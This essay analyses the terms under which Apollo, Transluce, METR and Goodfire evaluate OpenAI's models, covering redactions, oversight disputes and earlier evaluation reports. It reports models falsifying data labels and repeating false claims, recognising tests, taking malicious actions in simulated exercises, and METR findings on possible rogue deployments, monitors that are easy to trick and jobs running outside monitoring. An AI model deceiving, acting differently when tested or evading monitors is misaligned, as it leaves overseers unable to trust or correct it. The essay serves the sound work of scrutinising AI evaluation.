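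A firm deadline for OpenAI's decision matters more than a short one. The contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 required its written approval but set no deadline for a decision, so a slow reply could have had the same effect as a refusal.

Responsible disclosure also suits some findings better than others. An engineer can reconnect a monitor in an afternoon, but if a training run rewarded subversion, OpenAI might have to retrain the model. If Apollo had to wait until OpenAI had fixed every problem, the most serious findings could take the longest to appear. With a fixed waiting period, Apollo could publish even if the repair was incomplete, and leave out details that would help an attacker.

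### Disputes and the Safety and Security Committee

Transluce has described how it can contest OpenAI's decisions about access, redactions or other conditions:

1. It raises the disagreement with its contact at OpenAI.
2. It can then escalate the matter to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation.
3. If that is not enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

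OpenAI's protocols for the pilots also cover oversight and dispute resolution, so Apollo probably has a similar route. Direct contact with the committee is the most useful part, because otherwise the executives whose decision an evaluator was challenging could control how the committee heard about it.

The committee predates the pilots. OpenAI announced it in May 2024, and it oversees major model releases, according to a February 2025 update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). A separate Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, assesses risks and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership.

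Sam Altman was one of the committee's first members, but left in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members then were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all OpenAI directors. OpenAI said at the time that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety.

This power gives the committee some influence over any dispute, but it is poorly suited to settling an argument about a paragraph. Transluce writes only that it can escalate disagreements and raise concerns, not that the committee can order OpenAI to withdraw a redaction, open a system to evaluators or provide an attestation. An evaluator can probably expect the committee to pressure the executives, but can't count on a ruling.

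Transluce calls the committee independent, and it is in the sense that it answers to the Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the company that makes ChatGPT. But *OpenAI Report Card* points out that the Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. Of the Foundation's eleven directors, only Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, are not also on the company's board. Any committee of three or more Foundation directors therefore includes at least one who also has duties to the company.

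The website also lists directors' financial interests. D'Angelo, for example, holds equity in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a contract worth $20 billion. Such interests mean that "independent" describes the committee's place in the organisation better than its members, though they don't show that D'Angelo or anyone else would side with the company over a redaction.

Time may be as serious a problem as independence. An agreement with California's attorney general requires the Foundation to give the committee adequate staff and resources. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a coalition called Not For Private Gain questioned in November 2025 how much a few part-time directors could do. The website is a campaigning one and is harsh on OpenAI throughout, but the concern is reasonable. To judge whether the number of sessions in the invented case was truly confidential, a director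 would need to understand both the statistics and the commercial risk, or have staff who did.

The committee will at least be able to see what OpenAI removed from Transluce's report, because Transluce will give the committee its unredacted findings. This is a useful check on OpenAI's executives, who will know when they request a redaction that members of the Foundation's board can read the original. If the committee also receives Apollo's unredacted reports, at least one group outside the company's management will be able to read the evidence behind a finding.

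### Objections to the limits on employee contact

The restrictions on conversations have drawn more criticism than the redaction rules. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes to their access" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx thinks evaluators need open conversations with staff and access to Slack.

Former OpenAI safety researchers have also objected. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the pilots but thought they broke Altman's promise, titled one section of his commentary "Former OpenAI Safety Researchers Find These Conditions Unacceptable". Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, argued that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had real employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's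 promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to quietly walk back.

OpenAI answered some of this. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, wrote that the company was giving assessors "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, the ones that mattered most for the safety claims under assessment. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila said no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and the company expected to deepen the relationships over time.

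Ahmad's reply is a fair defence of a narrow pilot. Checkpoints and training data are probably more useful than a year of Slack messages for finding out whether a training run rewarded subversion. But the reply does not answer Von Arx's objection about blind spots.

Raila's point about standards is only partly right. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators work, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot. Embedded evaluation is new, and nobody has settled how much contact with staff is appropriate. That is a reason to start carefully, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised "employee-like access" two months earlier.

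### Whether employees will talk

Permission to talk is of little use to employees who are afraid to use it. Shortly after OpenAI signed the White House Accord, it dismissed three safety researchers: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece that Koch (2026) wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers deny this and say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond "the mandates of our jobs".

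Balesni's account is the most relevant to the pilots. He had been working with OpenAI's executives and board on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible, and says OpenAI explained that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang's account instead concerns an executive's email, which she says she opened accidentally after an IT error left it available to her, and reported within minutes.

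Koch and the other writers, who help AI whistleblowers, conclude that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Korbak's job was to deal with evaluators, and Balesni's account supports this conclusion, but OpenAI's public explanation does not mention evaluators and Wang's account does not involve them. OpenAI repeated its accusation without publishing further evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

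The dismissals could discourage staff from approaching Apollo, whatever really happened. An engineer considering it would know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about sensitive information, that one of them had been a contact for evaluators, and that Apollo must inform OpenAI before it and the engineer can talk properly.

The dismissals might have the opposite effect on employees on the whitelist, because the company's explicit approval to talk to evaluators gives them some protection if anyone later accuses them of going outside procedures. The dismissals may therefore make approved employees more valuable to Apollo and everyone else harder to reach. But even approved employees may be cautious, because approval to talk about a training run doesn't settle how frank they may be about its failures.

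OpenAI could ease the problem by promising publicly not to punish anyone for approaching an evaluator in good faith. Apollo could help readers judge the effect by reporting how many employees it interviewed, how many people outside the whitelist approached it, and how many of those conversations OpenAI allowed. If nobody outside the whitelist came forward in four months, that could mean people had little to report or were afraid to speak. Apollo's staff will have worked beside them and may be able to say which seemed more likely.

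## What Transluce, METR and Goodfire may publish

Transluce, METR and Goodfire each have their own agreement with OpenAI, so Apollo's terms don't reliably indicate theirs. Transluce posted its main terms on 13 November 2026, three days before OpenAI announced the pilots. Most of the detail about METR and Goodfire comes from OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. They are all also subject to the general rule, reported by NPR, that assessors may publish once OpenAI has redacted confidential information.

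| | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Models' internal workings, mainly during training |
| Main audience | OpenAI and the public | Not specified | OpenAI's researchers |
| Planned publications | A public report | Not specified | Findings as the work proceeds |
| Known restrictions | OpenAI may request redactions; no results about internal-only models | Only the general rule | Only the general rule |

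### Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests

Transluce will mainly assess the alignment evaluations OpenAI uses in post-training, the stages of training after a model has learned from large amounts of text. It will assess the models only to find out how well these evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by means the task's designers did not intend.

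OpenAI can be sincerely wrong about its own model if it relies on a bad test. If a test finds deception in 0.5% of cases, the model may be honest. But the situations may also have been so artificial that the model recognised them as tests, or the grader may have missed subtle lies. Transluce can investigate these possibilities by reading the transcripts, regrading some of them, and checking the chains of thought for signs that the model knew it was being tested.

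The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, so it should end around the middle of January 2027, with Christmas and New Year in between. Transluce's staff will work on site with a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, which OpenAI uses inside the company and has not released to the public. They will be able to read:

- the models' raw chains of thought
- some of OpenAI's unpublished alignment evaluations
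- a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs
- documents from OpenAI's safety cases

They may also run some of their own tools and evaluations on the models.

The training transcripts may be the most useful of these, because they show what models did outside the tests. Transluce could find in them a kind of manipulation that none of OpenAI's evaluations looks for, a gap it could not have seen from the evaluations alone. The safety case documents should show how heavily OpenAI relies on each test. A weak test does much more harm when it is the main evidence that a model is safe than when nobody relies on it.

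Transluce acknowledges that all this is "not comparable" to the employee-like access that Altman promised. Transluce does not list interviews with employees, although OpenAI's general description of the pilots includes discussions with researchers and engineers. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is normal, but a company could use the same power to keep out a critic. Transluce has not said whether it would tell the public if OpenAI rejected someone.

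### Editorial control and redactions

Transluce has editorial control over the conclusions and wording of its report. OpenAI has the right to see the report in advance and to request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information".

That phrase is very broad. Transluce has not published a rule like Apollo's against redactions requested simply because a finding is unfavourable, though its agreement may contain one.

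Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions. This covers a redaction that forces Transluce to weaken a conclusion. It may not cover a redaction that removes the evidence for a conclusion but leaves the conclusion intact, which Apollo's terms do cover. Transluce has promised to document the conditions it worked under, so it will probably find a way to explain such a redaction, but its published wording doesn't guarantee this.

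### The ban on results about internal-only models

Transluce may not publish any results related to internal-only models, so its public report will draw only on assessments of released models. This restriction is more serious than redaction because it excludes a whole subject in advance, whatever Transluce finds, whereas a redaction is made to a finished report and the two sides can argue about it.

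OpenAI presumably wants to protect information about what such models can do and how they behave. The ban can't be there to hide their existence, because Transluce has already announced that it will have access to at least one. OpenAI has some reason to protect this information, since competitors could use test results to estimate how strong its next release will be, and attackers might learn about weaknesses before OpenAI has fixed them. But the ban also covers results that would reveal very little, such as how often a test missed deception in an unnamed model.

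Outside researchers can test released models to some extent, though usually without raw chains of thought, but they cannot test internal-only models at all. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and Apollo Research expects some of the most severe risks during internal use. Transluce will therefore be able to tell the public least about internal-only models, where an outside assessment would add the most information.

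The ban could also make a test look better than it is. A test that works on one model may fail on a more capable one that is better at recognising tests or at telling lies that the grader accepts. In a hypothetical case, Transluce reads 500 transcripts from each of two models, all of which one of OpenAI's deception tests passed as honest. It finds that 5 of the released model's transcripts (1%) and 60 of the internal-only model's (12%) are deceptive. Transluce would be allowed to publish only the 1% figure. That figure would be accurate, but a reader who took it to show how well OpenAI checks its newest models would underestimate the rate by a factor of twelve.

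Transluce can reduce this risk by warning readers not to extend its conclusions to internal-only models. It would have to include the warning whatever it found. If it warned readers only when the internal-only model had done worse, the warning would reveal that result, and OpenAI could reasonably object.

Transluce may also be able to reproduce some problems. If its staff noticed a fault in a grader while testing an internal-only model, they could look for the same fault with a released model and publish what they found there. This would work for an ordinary programming error, but not for problems that appear only in more capable models, which are probably the ones other researchers would most like to hear about.

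It is also unclear what happens if OpenAI releases a model between the test and the report. Transluce writes that its public information will relate to "assessments conducted on released models". This could mean models that were public on the day of the test, in which case Transluce would have to repeat its work on the released version, possibly after its six weeks were over. It could also mean models that are public on the day of publication, and then the ban may only delay some results. The sensible rule would end the ban on each model when OpenAI releases it.

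The ban has one advantage over redaction, which is that OpenAI can't use it to remove only the bad results, because it applies to good ones too. Readers should therefore draw no conclusion from the absence of results about internal-only models. This holds only if OpenAI does not publish the flattering results itself, and Transluce's announcement does not mention a rule against that.

The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, so the ban need not stop OpenAI from acting on what Transluce discovers. If the aim is to fix OpenAI's tests, the right people will have the results. But Cotra's case for publishing evidence also applies here, because other companies may be using similar tests and couldn't learn from a failure known only to OpenAI and a board committee.

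### Transluce's record of access requests

Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot. It will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

This is more specific than most statements about access. Apollo may describe the limits of its access, whereas Transluce has committed to a particular record. If readers learn only that an evaluator "did not see" certain transcripts, they can't tell whether the evaluator wanted them. If they learn that Transluce asked for the transcripts and OpenAI refused, they know that people who had worked with the system thought the transcripts mattered. OpenAI also knows that its answer to each request will become public, which should make it more reluctant to refuse without a good reason.

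Readers will need to know what Transluce asked for as well as how many requests OpenAI approved. If OpenAI approved nine requests for minor documents and declined one for the transcripts of its most important test, the 90% approval rate would be misleading. The explanation of how each refusal affected the conclusions will be much more useful than the number of approvals.

The record could be incomplete in two ways. Evaluators who expect a refusal may not bother to ask, particularly in a six-week pilot, because each request takes time. Transluce has also promised to report the requests it makes during the work, which may leave out anything it sought but failed to get while negotiating the agreement. For example, a request for access to Slack might have failed in October and never appear in the record. Transluce could fill this gap by adding a short list of what it originally wanted.

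OpenAI may also ask for redactions in the record itself, since a precise description of an internal system is non-public information. A sentence such as "OpenAI declined our request for transcripts from one evaluation, so we draw no conclusion about that evaluation" would still tell readers most of what they need without revealing anything confidential.

### The fuller assessment planned for early 2027

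Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a more complete assessment of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, for which Transluce would have "broader and deeper" access. They have not finalised the details, so OpenAI could still offer less than Transluce hopes for.

The plan makes the pilot's limits easier to accept. Six weeks is enough to learn how OpenAI's tests work and examine a few closely, and Transluce would start the next assessment knowing which records it needs. The list of declined requests could be a first draft of the new terms. If OpenAI granted in spring what it had refused in December, that would be good evidence for its claim that it expects to deepen these relationships.

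The plan also gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Transluce hopes the pilot will lead to a larger programme of placing its evaluators inside AI companies, and a harsh first report might make that harder. It accepts no payment for the pilot, which removes one source of pressure, but wanting access can also put pressure on an evaluator. Its promise to publish the access requests helps, because readers will be able to see whether it pushed for more access.

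The term to look for in the new agreement is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Deeper access would teach Transluce more, but if the ban stayed, Transluce would also have more findings it couldn't publish.

### METR's assessment of a training run

OpenAI says it intends to conduct two assessments with METR. In the alignment assessment, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR will be able to sample the run's checkpoints, the monitors' records, and rollouts (complete records of a model's attempts at a task).

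According to the text that Mowshowitz quotes, METR "would independently set assessment priorities" within the selected run and the agreed access, resources and safety arrangements. METR can therefore decide what to look for in the run OpenAI has settled on. This freedom is valuable because the most interesting problems in a training run may be ones nobody thought to list beforehand, and an evaluator with a fixed list of questions might need permission to pursue them. For example, METR might begin by searching for models that cheat on coding tasks and notice that some of them delete their logs. It could then drop its original plan, examine earlier checkpoints to see when the deletions began, and set up experiments to provoke them.

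This freedom covers only the run itself. If the habit of deleting logs came from an earlier stage of training, METR might be able to show that the run did not create it, but not find out what did. It is also unclear from the word "sampling" who picks the sample, and METR would need a random one to estimate how common a behaviour was across the whole run.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* suggests what METR may investigate. Its proposal for assessing alignment covers a developer's internal incidents and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. Such suppression is hard to detect from incident counts, which fall both when a model misbehaves less and when it gets better at avoiding the monitor. With rollouts as well as monitoring records, METR could search the attempts that no monitor flagged to find out why the count fell.

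METR offers its proposal as a way for developers to produce evidence and share it with the public, so it evidently wants to publish. However, it does not appear to have said what it may publish about OpenAI's run. On 23 November, a week after the announcement, METR's list of updates had no post about the run. This is weak evidence, because the list leaves out some of METR's posts, including one from October on its approach to risk assessment.

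METR's terms for other work vary too much to settle the question. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it posted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Under terms like Anthropic's, readers of the OpenAI assessment would learn when a redaction mattered, whereas under the June terms they might learn only that OpenAI had approved the text.

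It would be especially useful to know whether METR may publish results about unreleased models. In its description, OpenAI does not say which model it is training in the run or whether the public can use it. If the model is internal-only, a ban like Transluce's would keep almost all of METR's findings from the public. No one has announced such a ban for METR, and Transluce's ban does not show that METR has one.

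OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the company's monitoring, following a recent exercise in which METR stress-tested its monitors.

### Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers

Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to OpenAI to analyse what happens inside models, using the company's own platform. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* describes one current method, which breaks down a model's activations into "features" that represent concepts. For instance, researchers might find one feature that is active when a model writes something false and another that is active when it reads a question about chemistry.

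This could be very useful during training. If engineers had found a feature that was reliably active during deception, they could measure it at each checkpoint and investigate when it became more active, even if the model's answers still looked honest. They might trace the change to a badly designed task and fix the task before the run ended. The method depends on identifying the feature correctly, and a feature that seems to represent deception may represent something broader, such as fiction or role-play.

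OpenAI says the main objective is training run monitoring, debugging and alignment. The primary audience is its own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. This fits Goodfire's stated aim of making AI that people can understand, debug and shape like software.

Apollo's public assessment will report whether the evidence supports a claim OpenAI has made, so that people outside the company can decide how far to believe it. Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI build better models. If it finds a fault and OpenAI's engineers repair it, Goodfire has done its job, even if nobody else hears about it. An assessor working for the public would still need to report that the fault had existed, how long it had gone unnoticed, and whether the repair worked.

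Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help with interpretability but thinks the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". That fairly describes its purpose, although OpenAI doesn't mention payment. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. If this is right, Goodfire has shown that it wants to remain separate from OpenAI. But a company that OpenAI recently wanted to buy, and that now helps debug its training runs, would not be well placed to judge those runs independently. OpenAI has not said that Goodfire will do so, though it does include Goodfire among the four "assessors".

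Goodfire will publish "learnings and findings" as the collaboration progresses, so some of its work could reach the public before Apollo or Transluce finishes a report. A good method for finding deceptive features would also help researchers at other companies. But a series of posts has no fixed set of questions to answer. Apollo's readers can notice if one of its four claims is missing, while Goodfire's readers will have no way to tell whether it left out problems that OpenAI had not fixed.

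OpenAI's description also does not specify who will choose what Goodfire publishes, whether Goodfire can report that OpenAI removed something, or whether it can discuss internal-only models. A restriction on discussing internal-only models could matter a good deal, because the models Goodfire monitors during training will usually not have been released yet.

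## Earlier reports in which evaluators stated their limits

Apollo and METR have previously published findings along with their limitations. In one case, the limitations undermined nearly all of an encouraging result. In others, the evaluators stated which parts of a conclusion readers could check and which they had to take on trust. Press coverage sometimes omitted these caveats.

### A low rate of misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra

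In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Apollo found in September that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36% of 100 runs. In response to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated its false claims to a human or failed to correct them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which contains Apollo's results, also reports that Astra produced no false labels in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do.

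From these figures alone, a reader would conclude that Astra was about 200 times less likely than Sol to falsify data. Chance can't explain the gap, since the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.10% to 0.27% for Astra and 27% to 46% for Sol.

Apollo nonetheless did not count the low rates as substantial evidence either way, because it had only three days for six test environments and Astra often voiced evaluation awareness. The rate of voiced awareness was 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and 50.6% at maximum effort.

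A rough calculation illustrates Apollo's concern. Suppose Astra voiced evaluation awareness in half its runs of the labelling task and never falsified anything in those runs. Its falsification rate in the other half would be 0.34%, about a hundredth of Sol's, so voiced awareness would explain little of the improvement. But a model may suspect a test without writing this down, and OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and puts less incriminating information in it. Apollo's figures are good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on this task, but they don't reliably show what Astra does when it has no reason to suspect a test.

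Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where it took malicious actions such as writing harmful code for an open-source project outside its assignment. It took such actions in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute noted that Astra frequently considered whether the environment was simulated. If Astra attacked only targets it knew to be fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones, which is a good reason for Apollo's caution in both directions.

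### How OpenAI presented the result

OpenAI printed Apollo's conclusion next to the figures, so readers of that passage see both the finding and its limit. However, the passage is deep in a long document, and the seven-point overview at the top doesn't mention Apollo. There, OpenAI wrote that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and referred readers to a later section for the limitations caused by evaluation awareness. OpenAI called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned" in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

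OpenAI also compared Astra with Sol by replaying 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Evaluation awareness was a problem here too, appearing in 9.6% of Astra's attempts and 2.8% of Sol's. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer of these flags. Apollo could not make the same comparison because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

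OpenAI therefore has reasonable evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in ordinary coding work, although the method can't rule out unspoken awareness of being tested. The evidence for the claim about the whole world is much weaker, because the system card's alignment results compare Astra only with OpenAI's other models.

On 9 September, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised its alignment section to say that the "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This was an improvement, but the version people read at launch lacked this caveat.

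The list of system card findings in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* says in one sentence that its July assessment found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. This sounds fairly reassuring, but it would have been less so if the summary had mentioned that Apollo lacked access to Sol's chain of thought. OpenAI disclosed that limit two months later, in the system card for Astra. Readers of the summary also wouldn't expect Sol to falsify data in 36% of runs of a later test. That result doesn't contradict the July finding, because the tests may have used different tasks and falsifying labels is far from catastrophic.

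Apollo also varies how strongly it states a limit. In October it tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors but voiced evaluation awareness significantly more often. Apollo wrote that this awareness reduced its confidence in the improvement, which is milder than its verdict on Astra. Argon also scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research. Apollo was therefore less confident that it knew the upper limit of Argon's abilities, because the tests could not measure anything higher.

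### Declining to assess Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 after receiving a checkpoint and doing some preliminary testing. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026) quotes an account in which Apollo "did not find any instances of egregious misalignment" during this work. According to Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness*, Apollo stopped there because the model's evaluation awareness was so strong that Apollo could not properly assess its alignment.

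Given that explanation, readers should draw no conclusion about the model's alignment from Apollo's work, although "no egregious misalignment" would otherwise sound like a modest pass. Declining also made the limit hard to leave out, because there was no percentage to quote without it. gentic.news presented the episode as a case study in evaluation awareness, so its coverage focused on the limit itself.

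It is debatable whether refusing was better than what Apollo did with Astra seven months later. A refusal can't mislead many people, but it gives other researchers no results to examine. Apollo's figures for Astra let researchers compare two models on the same task and see that Astra sometimes stuck to its false claims when questioned. Publishing the figures with a blunt warning seems more useful, as long as the warning stays with the figures.

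Outsiders could still examine Anthropic's own arguments about Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether the model might commit sabotage, after reading an unredacted version and other materials. It thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion.

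That criticism concerns only the support for the conclusion, which could still be true. An evaluator can make this kind of criticism without running any tests that the model might recognise. Apollo will be assessing claims at OpenAI, so it could similarly conclude that the company had not shown a claim to be true, even if Apollo had found nothing to disprove it.

### METR's study of agents at four companies

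The statement about redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* should make readers more confident. The report covers the risk from misaligned agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR got access to the companies' most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, and to unpublished information such as how the companies used those models.

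The main conclusion summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. METR did not conclude that this had happened, or that such a deployment could survive a serious attempt to shut it down.

The companies had considerable control over the published evidence. METR says in its thread about the work, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, that it wrote a private report for each company and that the companies could then approve which unpublished evidence to release. Readers might reasonably suspect that the companies held back whatever looked worst.

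METR wrote at the top of its executive summary that no redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. This statement lets readers who trust METR treat the published evidence as a fair guide to what persuaded it, instead of having to wonder how much was missing.

The statement covers only what METR saw. METR depended on the companies for information about internal use, and an outsider would have had difficulty noticing an incident or group of agents that a company had failed to mention. David Rein, whom METR placed inside Anthropic to attack its systems, could find some things for himself. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) lists the weaknesses he found, including overly broad permissions, cloud jobs that ran outside monitoring, and monitors that were trivial to trick.

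METR also left out of scope a large subject that URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-generated summary, identifies as the indirect undermining of human control. An agent might do this by subtly skewing a company's safety research, without starting a rogue deployment. A reader who missed the exclusion could think METR had assessed every way internal agents might cause harm. The same summary reports that monitors caught over 80% of the misbehaviour in artificial scenarios.

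80,000 Hours, which interviews researchers for a wide audience, ran an alarming headline asking whether AIs can "already start 'rogue deployments'". Its introduction gives the main reason for calm, which is that Rein found frontier models "comically bad" at key parts of the process, so they could not do meaningful damage for now. Anyone who read past the headline would have got a fairly accurate impression.

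### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's next large assessment is the closest precedent for the reports Apollo has promised. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people worked on the study. They held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, the computing power used in training, and employees' use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

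Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published two weeks before the work ended, announced that the company had started to give METR "employee-like access". METR's access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models still had limits, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The estimate depends a good deal on how METR does the analysis:

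| Basis for the estimate | Current speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

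Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It let METR state its highest-level conclusions freely but removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. The removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That reason is plausible for much of the material, since a rival that knew Anthropic's bottlenecks could avoid some of them, but readers can't tell whether it justifies every removal.

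METR opened its report with a summary of the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It admitted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. It also wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Without these statements, a reader might have thought that METR's case rested mostly on the benchmark analysis. That analysis supports a figure near two, but under some choices of method it is also compatible with almost no acceleration. METR's overall judgement drew on evidence that readers couldn't see, and METR warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team of honest experts might have read it differently, and METR's own staff had some disagreements about it.

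The redactions therefore reduced readers' ability to check the conclusion much more than they weakened the conclusion itself. Apollo's terms at OpenAI let it describe both effects, and METR's table is a good model for doing so.

### A dropped check and an understated estimate

METR also disclosed that it had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so the decision does not show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result.

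Without the disclosure, most readers would not have noticed the gap, because a report on the speed of research does not need to cover how much computing power Anthropic gives to safety. If Anthropic later describes that amount, readers of the report will know that METR did not verify it. Apollo has promised to name the questions it could not assess at OpenAI, and this case shows why the promise should cover questions dropped during the work as well as those excluded at the start.

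METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the relevant period or earlier, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It added that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator with this worry might understate a limit, and readers should allow for that.

METR published criticism even though Anthropic had redaction rights. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up in research thanks to AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated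 an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have tried to keep the private figures out of these reports but evidently didn't. This is evidence that an evaluator can publish unwelcome findings even when the company has broad redaction rights, although publication depended on Anthropic's restraint.

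### How coverage treated the redactions

The Associated Press gave METR's finding the most prominence. Its story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), opens by reporting that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The restriction to well-specified tasks comes later, along with several of METR's caveats. Chan and Huamani mention the redactions only as a limit on how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. They leave out METR's more serious admission, that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, and they give no range for the estimate.

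Many people would have seen only the headline and one-sentence description of Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the version that Scripps stations carried. The description includes the finding but none of its limits, so these people would have thought METR had established the doubling much more firmly than it had.

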